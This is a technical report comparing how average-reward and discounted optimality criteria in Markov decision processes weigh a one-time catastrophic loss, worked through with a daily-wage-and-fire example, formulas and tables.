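# How average-reward and discounted optimality criteria weigh a one-time catastrophic loss

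## What do average reward and discounted reward measure, and what is a one-time loss?

An optimality criterion is a rule for ranking the ways an agent could behave over time. If the agent stops after a known number of steps, we can add up its rewards and prefer the larger total. If it acts forever, the total is usually infinite, so operations research and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) mostly use one of two substitutes. The average-reward criterion ranks behaviour by the reward earned per step in the long run. The discounted criterion ranks it by the sum of all rewards, with later rewards given less weight. The two criteria rank constant streams of reward the same way, but they treat a large one-time loss differently. The loss leaves the long-run average unchanged, but lowers the discounted total by an amount that depends on when it occurs.

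### The decision problem

Both criteria apply to a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, require the state to contain all the information that affects the next reward and the next state. If old wiring makes a fire more likely, for example, the state must include the wiring's age. Losses count as negative rewards, so a disaster is either a very negative reward at one step or a run of low rewards over many steps.

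A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state or the whole history so far. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step. Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, the MDP generates a random sequence of rewards r_0, r_1, r_2, ..., and a criterion turns that sequence into a single score.

The rest of this report uses the following example. An agent earns a wage of 1 a day, and a single fire costs it 1,000. It still earns its wage on the day of the fire, so its reward is −999 that day and 1 on every other day.

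After T days, an agent that has had no fire has a total reward of T, and an agent that has had the fire has T − 1,000. On any day after the fire, the first agent is ahead by 1,000. But as T grows without bound, both totals go to infinity, and Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, state the usual convention that two infinite values cannot be compared. Some reward streams have no total at all. If rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running sum alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The plain sum does work when rewards eventually stop, as in a game that ends, but the agent's daily wage never stops.

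Average reward and discounted reward both use expected rewards, an approach Puterman and Chan call risk neutral. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 therefore counts the same as a certain loss of 100 on the same day. Neither criterion adds an extra penalty for large losses, so a designer who wants one has to include it in the rewards.

### Two scores for an endless stream

The average-reward criterion divides by time before it takes the limit. The gain of a policy from a starting state s is

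g(s) = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) · E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}],

where E stands for the expected value. In words, it is the expected sum of the first T rewards, divided by T, as T grows without bound. The name refers to growth: in the long run the expected total rises by g per step. An agent that collects its wage every day has a gain of 1. In an MDP with finitely many states the limit exists for every stationary policy. It can fail to exist for a policy that keeps changing, for instance one that works and idles in alternate stretches, each ten times as long as the last, so that the average never settles.

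Average reward suits problems in which no time matters more than another. Puterman and Chan give the example of a controller that sets the service rate of a queue every second. A customer served an hour from now is worth as much as one served now, and the operator cares about how the system performs once it is running. The drawback is that early rewards don't affect the average. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, write that average reward weights all times equally and depends on steady-state behaviour, while discounting puts more weight on early costs, so initial conditions matter. Sennott, writing on average reward in problems with infinitely many states, describes the best achievable average as a measure of performance far into the future, "neglecting short-term behavior". Here, "short-term" can mean any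 finite period, even a million years.

The discounted criterion keeps the sum and makes it converge. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. The discounted value of a policy from state s is

v_γ(s) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …],

that is, the expected sum of γ^t r_t over all t. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.99 if it comes tomorrow, about 0.37 if it comes in 100 days, and about 0.00004 if it comes in 1,000 days. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so a wage of 1 for ever has a discounted value of exactly 100. The same quantity, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still carry noticeable weight. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 days, and those first 100 days hold about 63 per cent of all the weight there is.

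Sometimes the problem determines γ. When money earns interest, a factor of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1 per cent per step. γ can also be the chance that the process continues after each step. If the process has a chance of 1−γ of ending at every step, the expected undiscounted total up to the end equals the discounted value. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that this second interpretation can be inaccurate where the chance of ending depends on the state or on the agent's actions. If the agent's carelessness can start a fire that puts it out of business, the fire should therefore be modelled as a state that the agent cannot leave, rather than included in γ. In many other problems, the designer chooses γ simply to make the sum converge. The weight of a distant fire then depends on that choice rather than on any fact about interest or survival.

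According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Richard Bellman studied the discounted total in 1957, and Ronald Howard examined the gain in 1960 because the plain total may be infinite. In 1962, David Blackwell addressed the same problem by looking for policies that are optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic basis for Blackwell optimality*, and others call this property Blackwell optimality.

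### Four kinds of loss

A disaster's effect on the gain depends on what happens afterwards and hardly on how bad the day itself was. The four versions of the fire therefore differ in how the loss unfolds over time.

| Kind of loss | What the fire does | Daily rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Single lump | Costs 1,000 on one day | 1, 1, −999, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Finite outage | Stops the wage for d days | 1, 1, then d zeros, then 1, 1, … |
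| Recurring loss | Costs 1,000 again and again | 1, 1, −999, 1, …, 1, −999, 1, … |
| Trap | Ends the wage for good | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, … |

An outage of 1,000 days causes the same total loss as the lump but spreads it over nearly three years, so discounting treats the two differently. A recurring loss keeps happening at a rate that does not fall to zero, such as once every ten years on average. The condition on the rate matters because a learning agent may keep having fires forever, but at longer and longer intervals, so that the share of days with a fire falls toward zero.

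A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which the best gain the agent can achieve is permanently lower. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, define the optimal gain separately for each starting state, as the best gain that any policy achieves from there. In a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from every state to every other, the optimal gain is the same everywhere, so there are no traps and a mistake can always be undone. If the state space contains separate regions that the agent can enter but not leave, the optimal gain may differ between regions, and a single choice may commit the agent to a worse one. Yu and Heidt give the examples of a robot that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back, and one that takes a risky route and damages its own parts beyond repair.

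The lump and the outage are recoverable losses, meaning that the agent can afterwards earn the best gain that was available to it before. It recovers its rate of earning, but not the money it lost. The agent in the example already earns the most it can, so it can't make up the 1,000 and stays that far behind forever.

This definition differs from ordinary usage in two ways. Suppose the fire destroys an irreplaceable painting worth 1,000 to its owner. Most people would call the loss irreversible, but as long as the wage continues at 1 a day, it is a single lump and recoverable. An accident that permanently cuts the wage from 1 to 0.99 is a trap, though few people would call it a disaster. Below, "catastrophic" refers only to the size of a loss, and a catastrophic loss is permanent only where it is described as a trap.

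*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophe" for irreparable errors, and explains that a self-driving car "cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later". Taken literally, this definition also covers a one-time loss of 1,000, since no amount of good work makes up for it. But the paper analyses MDPs with traps, in which the agent may be unable to get back to where it was and nobody resets it. In the simplest case, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know in advance which is which.

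Heaven or Hell is difficult only for an agent that doesn't know its MDP and has to learn, and traps have received most attention in the literature on learning. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) attributed the difficulty of learning by acting to traps, because an agent that starts out ignorant will take some wrong actions and must be able to recover from them. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. A fire that causes a one-time loss is compatible with that assumption, whether the loss is 1,000 or a billion.

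*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines "recoverable" more strictly, in terms of discounted value. It compares an agent that behaves as badly as possible until some date and then switches to the optimal policy with an agent that behaves optimally all along. The environment is recoverable if the gap between their prospects from that date shrinks to zero as the date moves later. Suppose the agent can start an outage of d days whenever it likes. Full wages always return, so the loss is recoverable in the sense defined earlier. But with a fixed γ, an agent at the start of an outage has prospects worth only γ^d of the full amount, whether it is day 10 or day 10 million, so the gap does not shrink and the environment fails the stricter test. It would pass under a form of discounting whose effective horizon lengthens over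 time, because an outage of fixed length would then take up a shrinking share of that horizon. Unless otherwise noted, this report uses "recoverable" in the first sense, which does not depend on a discount factor.

### Two questions about the fire

An agent that knows its MDP can compute the best policy under either criterion. Under that policy, the agent might give up some reward to prevent the fire, let the fire happen to keep that reward, or arrange for it to happen later. Each of these can be optimal for some combination of the criterion, the reward given up for prevention, and when the fire would happen.

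A learner does not know its MDP and has to learn about it by acting, which may cause fires. Researchers evaluate learners by regret, which is how much less reward a learner earns than a stated reference. In the average-reward setting, the reference is usually the optimal gain multiplied by the number of steps (Boone and Gaujal, 2025, *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*). The second question is how much a fire adds to regret, and whether a learner can burn the place down and still have low regret.

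## How does each criterion score a loss that happens once?

What an agent does about the fire and how much regret the fire adds both depend on how much the fire lowers the agent's score. We can measure this reduction under each criterion by comparing the scores of two agents whose daily rewards are identical except that one suffers the loss. Average reward gives the reduction as an amount per day forever, while discounting gives it as a single total valued at day 0.

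### A lump under average reward

Suppose the loss is a single amount L on day t. After T days, where T > t, the two agents' totals differ by L, so their averages differ by L/T. This difference goes to zero as T grows without bound, so the two agents have the same gain.

The proof requires only that L and t be finite. After 10,000 days, the agent that had the fire has averaged 0.9 a day, and after a million days 0.999. If the fire had cost a billion, the average would be −999 after a million days and would reach 0.999 only after a trillion. The average takes longer to approach its limit after a larger loss, but the limit is 1 in both cases. If the fire is uncertain, the same argument works with the expected loss in place of L, as long as that expectation is finite.

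Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, proves the same for any finite stretch of rewards. Split the first m days into the first k and the rest. The overall average is then

(k/m) × (average of the first k days) + ((m−k)/m) × (average of the rest).

With k fixed, k/m goes to zero as m grows, so the early days have no effect on the limiting average, whatever happened in them. Hutter calls this an "obvious fact (and problem)".

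An example from Yu and Heidt has the same structure as the fire example. An agent can leave a loop of three states for a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. From one of the three, the direct route to the exit gives a reward of −K, while a detour through the third state gives a reward of 2 on the way to the same exit. Both routes have a gain of 1 however large K is, even though their total rewards differ by K + 2.

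In a finite MDP under a stationary policy, every state is either transient, so the expected number of visits to it is finite, or recurrent, so an agent that starts there keeps returning forever. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that rewards earned in transient states do not affect the gain. A fire that can happen only once occurs in a transient state, so it does not affect the gain, however large the loss.

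### Outages of random length

An outage of fixed length adds no difficulty. If it costs at most c a day for d days, the total is at most cd, and the argument for a lump applies. The length can also be random. Let D be the number of days the outage lasts, and suppose that it ends with probability 1. Counting from its first day as day 0, the outage is still running on day t exactly when D is greater than t. The expected number of days lost by day T is therefore

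P(D > 0) + P(D > 1) + … + P(D > T−1).

Dividing by T gives the average of the first T of these probabilities. Since the outage is certain to end, P(D > t) falls to zero as t grows, so the average also falls to zero as T grows. The expected loss per day is at most c times that average, so the gain doesn't change.

Nothing in this argument involves the expected length of the outage, which may be infinite. Suppose the chance that the outage lasts more than t days is 1/(t+1). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the expected length is infinite, but they add up slowly. Over the first million days, the agent expects to lose about 14.4 days' wages, or 0.0000144 a day. (Such an outage needs infinitely many states or a policy that changes over time. Under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, an outage that is certain to end has a finite expected length.)

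A temporary outage can lower the gain if the daily loss is unbounded. Suppose an outage has an even chance of ending after each day, and the daily loss doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on while it continues. Counting the first day as day 0, the outage is still running on day t with probability 1/2^t, and the loss is then 2^t, so the expected loss is 1 every day. The gain falls from 1 to 0, even though the outage is certain to end and lasts two days on average. This can't happen in a finite MDP, which has only finitely many different expected rewards, so the daily loss is bounded.

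If the outage may never end, P(D > t) falls toward q, the probability that it is permanent, and the gain falls by q times the daily loss. With a daily loss of 1, a one-in-a-hundred chance that the fire closes the business for good lowers the gain by 0.01. When the daily loss is constant, the gain depends on the outage's length only through q.

### Losses that do lower the gain

A fire every 10,000 days lowers the average daily reward by 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, so the gain falls from 1 to 0.9. In general, if the agent has had N fires by day T, its average up to that day is lower by 1,000 × N/T. The gain stays at 1 if N grows more slowly than T.

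N can still grow without limit. Suppose fires break out on the square-numbered days (1, 4, 9, 16, ...). By day T there have been about √T fires, which lower the average by about 1,000/√T. After a million days the agent has had about 1,000 fires, and the losses cancel everything it has earned, so its average is about 0. The average rises to 0.9 after 100 million days and 10,000 fires, and to 0.999 after a trillion days. It approaches 1 as T grows, so the gain is 1 even though the fires never stop and their total loss is infinite.

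*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies robust MDPs, in which the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and is scored under the worst of them. The paper compares a policy's total expected reward over T steps with what the optimal average would give over the same steps. Wang and Si construct an MDP in which, for any growth rate slower than T, some policy achieves the optimal average even though its shortfall grows faster than that rate. They also show that no policy can maintain a lead over the optimal average that grows without limit.

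The square-number pattern also requires a changing policy or infinitely many states. Under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the state in which fires break out is either transient, so the expected number of fires is finite, or recurrent, so fires occur at a steady positive rate once the agent reaches it. Learning agents can produce the pattern because their policies change.

Outages that become ever rarer can still affect an agent's long-run average reward if they lengthen in proportion to its age. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, analyse a sequence that amounts to an agent losing its wage of 1 a day from day n! to day 2 × n!, for every n, where n! is the product of the whole numbers up to n. One outage runs from day 720 to day 1,440, and the next from day 5,040 to day 10,080. Every outage ends, and the good stretches between them grow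 longer. But each outage lasts as long as the agent had lived when it began, so the average falls to about one half before climbing back towards 1. The average never settles, so the gain, defined as a limit, does not exist.

A trap lowers the gain, however small the daily loss. A permanent wage cut from 1 to 0.99 costs 0.01 a day, so it takes 100,000 days, or about 274 years, to cost as much as the fire. Average reward gives the agent that had the fire the higher score, even though that agent is the poorer of the two until then.

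### The discounted cost depends on the date

Discounted value is a weighted sum, so the cost of a loss is the weighted sum of the rewards lost. A lump L on day t costs

γ^t L.

An outage that stops the wage for d days from day t costs γ^t + γ^(t+1) + … + γ^(t+d−1). If we multiply this sum by 1−γ, everything cancels except γ^t − γ^(t+d), so the cost is

γ^t (1−γ^d)/(1−γ).

For a trap that ends the wage for good, d is infinite and γ^d is zero, which leaves

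γ^t/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, the costs as seen from day 0 are as follows.

| Loss begins on day | Weight of that day | Fire (1,000 at once) | 500-day outage | Trap (no wage ever again) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.3 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 366 | 36.4 | 36.6 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 6.6 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.04 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

The outage and the trap cost nearly the same on every line. If both begin today, their costs differ only by the present value of all the wages from day 500 on, which is 0.66. Under average reward, the outage costs nothing, while the trap reduces the gain to zero. Under discounting, a recoverable loss costs nearly as much as a permanent one if it lasts much longer than the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9999, the effective horizon is 10,000 days, so the same 500-day outage costs only 488, while the trap costs 10,000.

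At γ = 0.99, the fire is worse than the trap under the discounted criterion, but the trap is worse under average reward. All future wages together have a discounted value of only 100, so a fire today is ten times as large a loss as losing them all. Under average reward, the fire counts as a loss of zero and the trap as a loss of 1 a day. If the fire and the trap happen on the same day, the trap becomes the larger discounted loss when 1/(1−γ) exceeds 1,000, which happens when γ is above 0.999.

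Discounting also shrinks a loss that is spread over time. A 1,000-day outage loses the same total as the fire, but if both start today, its discounted loss is just under 100, against 1,000 for the fire. For an outage of random length D that starts today, the expected discounted loss is the sum of γ^t P(D > t) over all t. For the outage with infinite expected length described above, that sum is 4.65 days' wages. Both criteria score this loss as small, but for different reasons. Average reward divides the lost days by an unlimited lifetime, while discounting gives little weight to the distant days that only an exceptionally long outage would reach.

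The two criteria can rank schedules of repeated fires in opposite orders. Fires on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on leave the gain unchanged, but their discounted loss is about 8,340 at γ = 0.99 because many come early. A fire every 10,000 days, starting on day 10,000, lowers the gain by 0.1 but has a discounted loss of less than 10^−40.

### How far ahead a large loss still counts

The effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) is only one way to measure how far ahead the weights reach. Hutter calls it the quasi-horizon and uses "effective horizon" for the number of days after which half the weight is left, about 69 at γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) lets the remaining fraction vary. If that fraction is one per cent, the horizon at γ = 0.99 is 459 days.

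These figures describe only the weights, and a large enough loss still matters well beyond them. A lump L on day t outweighs one day's wage today as long as γ^t L is greater than 1, or t is less than ln L / ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.99, that gives 687 days for a loss of 1,000 and 2,062 days for a loss of a billion, so making the fire a million times worse only triples the period. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds 229 days. With a fixed γ, there is therefore always a fairly near date after which even an enormous loss counts for almost nothing.

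### Why the cost can rise without changing the plan

In its usual form, discounting measures delay from the present, so the discounted loss from a fire grows as the fire approaches. A fire due on day 500 counts as a loss of 6.6 on day 0, 366 on day 400, and the full 1,000 on day 500.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call a way of discounting time-inconsistent if the plans that maximise discounted reward change over time. Geometric discounting is time-consistent because each day that passes multiplies the weight of every future reward by the same factor, 1/γ. The relative weights of any two future rewards therefore stay the same, and so does the agent's choice between them.

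Suppose a repair on day 100, costing 300, would prevent a fire on day 110. Discounted to day 0 at γ = 0.99, the repair costs 110 and the fire 331. Discounted to day 100, they cost 300 and 904. On both days the fire costs about three times as much as the repair, so an agent that plans the repair on day 0 will carry it out on day 100.

Economists often model people as discounting hyperbolically, which gives a reward n days away a weight such as 1/(1+n). From day 0, the repair then counts as a loss of 2.97 and the fire as a loss of 9.01, again about three times as much, so the agent plans the repair. On day 100, the repair counts as a loss of 300, while the fire, still ten days off, counts as a loss of only 91. The agent cancels the repair, although it has learned nothing new. Many people reverse their preferences about money in the same way. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but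 a month later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day.

Lattimore and Hutter also describe an agent that counts only the next two steps, in a setting where waiting slightly increases the reward. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the next one, so it never collects anything.

They also prove a general condition. An agent that may use a different list of weights at each age is time-consistent exactly when its weights at any age, for all remaining dates, are a constant multiple of its original weights for those dates. If the weights depend only on delay, only geometric discounting meets this condition. Tomorrow's list is today's list shifted by one day, and it must also be a multiple of today's weights for the same dates, so each weight is a fixed multiple of the one before. The economist Robert Strotz had obtained this result in the 1950s. *Equilibrium policies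 when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) states it in terms of spending: the rate at which a person would trade consumption on one future date for consumption on another stays fixed over time only under exponential discounting, the continuous-time version of geometric discounting.

### Weights that depend on the agent's age

The condition leaves another way to be consistent, which is to attach a weight to each date once and for all. The reward of day k then has the weight γ_k whatever day it is now. Hutter defines the value from day k onward as

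V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_(k+1) r_(k+1) + …)/Γ_k,

where Γ_k is the sum of all the weights from day k on. Dividing by Γ_k puts the value on the scale of a daily wage, so that a steady wage of 1 has a value of 1 at every age.

Hutter recommends weighting day k by roughly 1/k², for example with γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)). This weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the weights from day k on add up to 1/k, and half of that total belongs to day 2k and later. An agent of age k therefore looks about k days ahead, without anyone choosing a time scale in advance. Hutter remarks that people behave a little like this, since someone aged k rarely plans for more than the next k years.

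For the fire this has two consequences.

| Age in days | Loss 100 days off, compared with the same loss today | Fall in V_k if the fire happens today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 500 |
| 100 | 25% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.1 |

With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, the corresponding figures are 37% and 10 at every age. Hutter's weights make an old agent nearly indifferent between a fire today and one in 100 days, but they also mean that any single fire, including one today, lowers the value less as the agent ages. At the age of a million days, a fire that day lowers the value by 0.001. Reducing the bias towards the present in this way brings the agent closer to the average-reward criterion, which gives no weight to a one-time loss.

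### What happens as γ approaches 1

With geometric weights, dividing by Γ_k is the same as multiplying the discounted value by 1−γ. A wage of 1 then scores 1 under every γ, so we can compare scores across discount factors and with the gain. A fire or a trap that starts on day 100 lowers the score by the following amounts.

| γ | Fire, plain cost | Fire, cost × (1−γ) | Trap, cost × (1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
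| 0.99 | 366 | 3.66 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 905 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 990 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.99999 | 999 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

As γ approaches 1, the discounted loss γ^t L rises to the full L, while the normalised loss (1−γ)γ^t L falls to zero. The trap's normalised loss rises to 1, which is the whole gain. The normalised limits agree with a standard theorem that Dewanto and Gallagher take from Puterman's MDP textbook: for a stationary policy in a finite MDP, (1−γ) times the discounted value converges to the gain.

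For any fixed γ below 1, multiplying every policy's value by 1−γ does not change their ranking. An agent that has the fire scores below an otherwise identical agent without it at every γ from 0.99 to 0.99999. The two tie only in the limit as γ approaches 1, where the normalised difference reaches zero. Discounting "with γ near 1" therefore counts the fire in full if γ stays below 1, but not at all if the normalised score is taken to its limit.

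The order of the limits also matters. For any fixed γ a designer picks, the discounted loss falls to zero as the fire moves further into the future, so a late enough fire counts for almost nothing. If the date is fixed instead, the discounted loss rises to 1,000 as γ approaches 1. To count a fire at 90 per cent or more of its full loss, the effective horizon has to be at least about 9.5 times as long as the delay. A fire a million days away therefore needs a γ of about 0.9999999.

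The link between the two criteria holds beyond MDPs. Bishop and colleagues recall classical theorems that cover any sequence of rewards bounded above or below. If the normalised discounted value converges as γ approaches 1, the long-run average converges to the same number. If they don't converge, the average swings at least as widely as the discounted value. In the sequence whose outages run from day n! to day 2 × n!, the average swings between 1/2 and 1, and the normalised discounted value between 3/4 and 1. The discounted value's lower limit is 3/4 because one of these outages takes up a share x − x² of the total weight, where x is γ raised to the power n!, and x − x² is never more than 1/4.

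### Scoring from the far future

Hutter connects the criteria differently, by keeping the weights fixed and letting k, the day from which the agent counts its discounted rewards, go to infinity. Hutter's theorem states that if the long-run average exists and V_k converges as k grows, the two limits are equal. The theorem holds for any bounded sequence of rewards, including those from environments that are not MDPs, and for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

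Part of the proof treats a discounted value as a mixture of averages. A decreasing sequence of weights can be written as a sum of flat blocks of different lengths, and the rewards under each block contribute their plain average. If all the long averages are close to some number, a mixture of them should be close to it as well. However, V_k leaves out the days before k. The argument still works if the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, so the existence of the average then guarantees that V_k converges. If the horizon grows in proportion to k or more slowly, convergence of V_k guarantees that the average exists. Weights such as 1/(k(k+1)) satisfy both conditions.

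Geometric weights have a constant horizon, so the long-run average can exist even when V_k does not converge. The fires on square-numbered days are an example, with a long-run average of 1. At γ = 0.99, once the fires are far apart, V_k falls to about −9 on the day of each fire and returns to near 1 the next day, so it never converges. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the upcoming fires lower V_k by at most about 333/√k plus the share of a single fire, and V_k converges to 1, as the theorem requires.

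A single past fire affects neither limit. The average divides the loss by an ever larger number of days, so its contribution shrinks toward zero. V_k omits the loss entirely once k is later than the day of the fire, because the sum starts at day k.

Dewanto and Gallagher show that, for a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the average of the normalised discounted values of the states, weighted by the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, exactly equals the gain. This holds for every γ, not just in the limit. A state that the agent passes through once has a long-run share of zero, so a one-time fire there doesn't affect the average, even at γ = 0.5. The fire counts in the usual discounted score because scoring starts on a day before the fire, not because of discounting alone. With γ = 0.99, a fire on day 100 lowers the score from day 0 by 366 and has no effect on the score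 from day 101.

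## When will an optimal agent accept a disaster it can recover from?

An agent that knows its MDP can compare the fire with what it would have to give up to avoid it. What it must give up differs across the five choices in the table. In each choice, the agent decides on day 0, and the fire happens that day unless the agent prevents or postpones it. An average-reward agent maximises the gain, and a discounting agent maximises the discounted value for some fixed γ.

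| Choice | Average-reward agent | Discounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the same wage with or without the fire | Indifferent | Avoids the fire |
| Accept the fire for a raise of 0.01 a day | Accepts | Accepts if γ is above about 0.99999 |
| Pay 0.5 a day forever to prevent the fire | Refuses | Pays if γ is below 0.9995 |
| Postpone the fire at no cost | Indifferent | Postpones as long as it can |
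| Accept the fire, or run a one-in-a-million risk of losing the wage for good | Accepts the fire | Runs the risk unless 1−γ is below one in a billion |

### Two routes to the same wage

Suppose two routes lead to the same job, and one of them goes through the fire, which causes an immediate loss of 1,000. Both routes have a gain of 1, so an average-reward agent is indifferent between them. The safe route has a discounted value of 1/(1−γ) and the other has 1/(1−γ) − 1,000, so a discounting agent takes the safe route whatever its γ. It would still do so if the safe route carried an immediate penalty of less than 1,000. The average-reward agent would remain indifferent whatever the size of that penalty.

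Ties like this are common. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) gives an example in which every stationary policy has a gain of −1. All of them are optimal under average reward, and they differ only in the rewards the agent collects before it settles into its long-run pattern. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore call the criterion "underselective". Their most extreme case is a task that ends, which is usually modeled with a final state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no reward. Every policy then has a gain of 0. Under average reward, an agent running a business that is certain to close someday is therefore indifferent to everything that happens before it closes.

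An average-reward agent would not give up any of its daily wage to cause the fire, but the criterion gives it no reason to avoid the fire either. Its choice therefore depends on something else, such as the order in which a program lists the actions. Small estimation errors can also decide the choice. If the agent estimates the two gains from data and gets 1.0000001 for the route with the fire and 1 for the other, it takes the route with the fire. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, consider gain-optimal policies poorly suited to practice, because there are usually several of them and the criterion ignores short-term costs. One remedy is to break ties by the bias, which does count the fire.

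A discounting agent can have the same problem if its γ is too close to 1. With an effective horizon of 10^11 days, both routes are worth about 10^11, and a computer that keeps seven significant digits can't distinguish 10^11 from 10^11 − 1,000. Limited precision therefore puts an upper limit on the useful values of γ, as *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* points out.

### A fire in exchange for a raise

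Now suppose an agent that accepts the fire today will earn 1.01 a day from tomorrow on. Accepting raises the gain from 1 to 1.01, so the average-reward agent accepts. It would also accept if the fire caused a loss of a billion, even though the extra 0.01 a day would take about 274 million years to make up for it.

To a discounting agent, the raise is worth

0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.01γ/(1−γ).

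This is more than 1,000 when γ/(1−γ) is more than 100,000, so γ must be above about 0.99999. Without discounting, the raise makes up for the fire after 100,000 days, and the discounting agent accepts only if its effective horizon is at least about that long. For a fire that costs a billion, 1−γ would have to be below 10^−11.

### A permanent payment to prevent one fire

Suppose instead that the agent can sign a contract to pay 0.5 a day forever, starting today, to prevent the fire. Signing reduces the gain from 1 to 0.5, so the average-reward agent refuses. It would also refuse to pay 0.0001 a day.

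A discounting agent counts the payments as a total loss of 0.5/(1−γ) and the fire as a loss of 1,000, so it signs if γ is below 0.9995. With γ = 0.99, the payments count as a loss of only 50, and the agent signs. With γ = 0.9999, they count as a loss of 5,000, and it lets the fire happen. The less patient agent is therefore the more cautious one. The undiscounted payments add up to more than the loss from the fire after 2,000 days, but this matters only to an agent that gives enough weight to the years after that.

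If the fire is due later, an agent can also be too impatient to sign. A fire on day t costs 1,000γ^t, so the agent signs today if

(1−γ)γ^t > 0.0005.

For a fire on day 100, the contract is worthwhile when γ is between about 0.956 and 0.9995. At lower values the agent discounts the fire too heavily, and at higher values it gives too much weight to the endless payments. The range narrows for later fires, and if the fire is more than 735 days away, the contract isn't worthwhile at any discount factor.

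The average-reward agent refuses to sign only because the payments never end. If they stopped after 100,000 days, it would be indifferent between signing and not signing, even though signing would mean paying 50,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000.

### A fire that the agent can postpone

In this case the agent can postpone the fire without penalty. The average-reward agent is indifferent to when or whether the fire happens, because its gain is 1 in every case. Each day of delay reduces the discounted loss from the fire, so the discounting agent chooses the last date available, or postpones the fire forever if there is no last date.

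A discounting agent may postpone the fire even if delay makes it worse. Suppose the fire costs 1,000 on day 0 and the cost grows by 1 per cent a day. At γ = 0.99, each day of delay multiplies the discounted cost by 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999, so the agent prefers to wait. After 1,000 days the fire costs about 21 million, which is equivalent to a loss of 905 on day 0. The average-reward agent is indifferent between losing 1,000 on day 0 and losing 21 million on day 1,000.

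The discounting agent will also pay to delay the fire. At γ = 0.99, delaying the original fire by one day cuts its discounted cost from 1,000 to 990, so the agent accepts any daily fee below 10. If the fee is 9 and the wage is 1, the agent loses 8 a day forever, and after 112 days its fees total more than the fire would have cost. An average-reward agent rejects this policy because the policy's gain is −8.

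### A certain fire or a small risk of ruin

Suppose the agent must either accept the fire for certain or run a one-in-a-million risk of losing its wage for good, starting today. The fire leaves the gain at 1, while the risk lowers it to 0.999999, so the average-reward agent accepts the fire. It would accept any one-time loss, however large, to remove the risk.

For the discounting agent, the expected loss from the risk is 10^−6/(1−γ), which exceeds 1,000 only if 1−γ is below 10^−9. The agent therefore takes the risk unless its effective horizon is longer than a billion days, or about 2.7 million years. The average-reward agent, which would accept a fire costing a billion in exchange for a small raise, is thus far more careful about ruin than almost any discounting agent.

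### Permanent differences come first

These results follow from comparing two options, one of which has a gain that is higher by d but a one-time loss that is larger by L. The average-reward agent takes that option whenever d is greater than zero, however large L is. The discounting agent values the permanent difference in gain at d/(1−γ), so it takes the option when its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is longer than L/d. This threshold is 100,000 days for the raise (plus one, because the raise starts tomorrow), 2,000 days for the contract and a billion days for the risk of ruin. When the agent chooses a route or a date, d is zero, so the discounting agent prefers the smaller or later loss at any horizon.

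Average reward therefore ranks any permanent difference, however small or improbable, above any finite loss.

For any given L and d, a discounting agent with γ close enough to 1 makes the same choice as the average-reward agent. Smallwood showed in 1966, as Dewanto and Gallagher report, that the range of γ in a finite MDP divides into a finite number of intervals, each with a single policy that is optimal throughout. With the contract against a fire on day 100, there are three intervals. The agent refuses the contract in the lowest, signs it in the middle one, and refuses it in the highest. In the last interval, which extends up to 1, the optimal policy always has the highest gain. But that interval begins at a different point in each MDP, and no single γ falls within it for every MDP.

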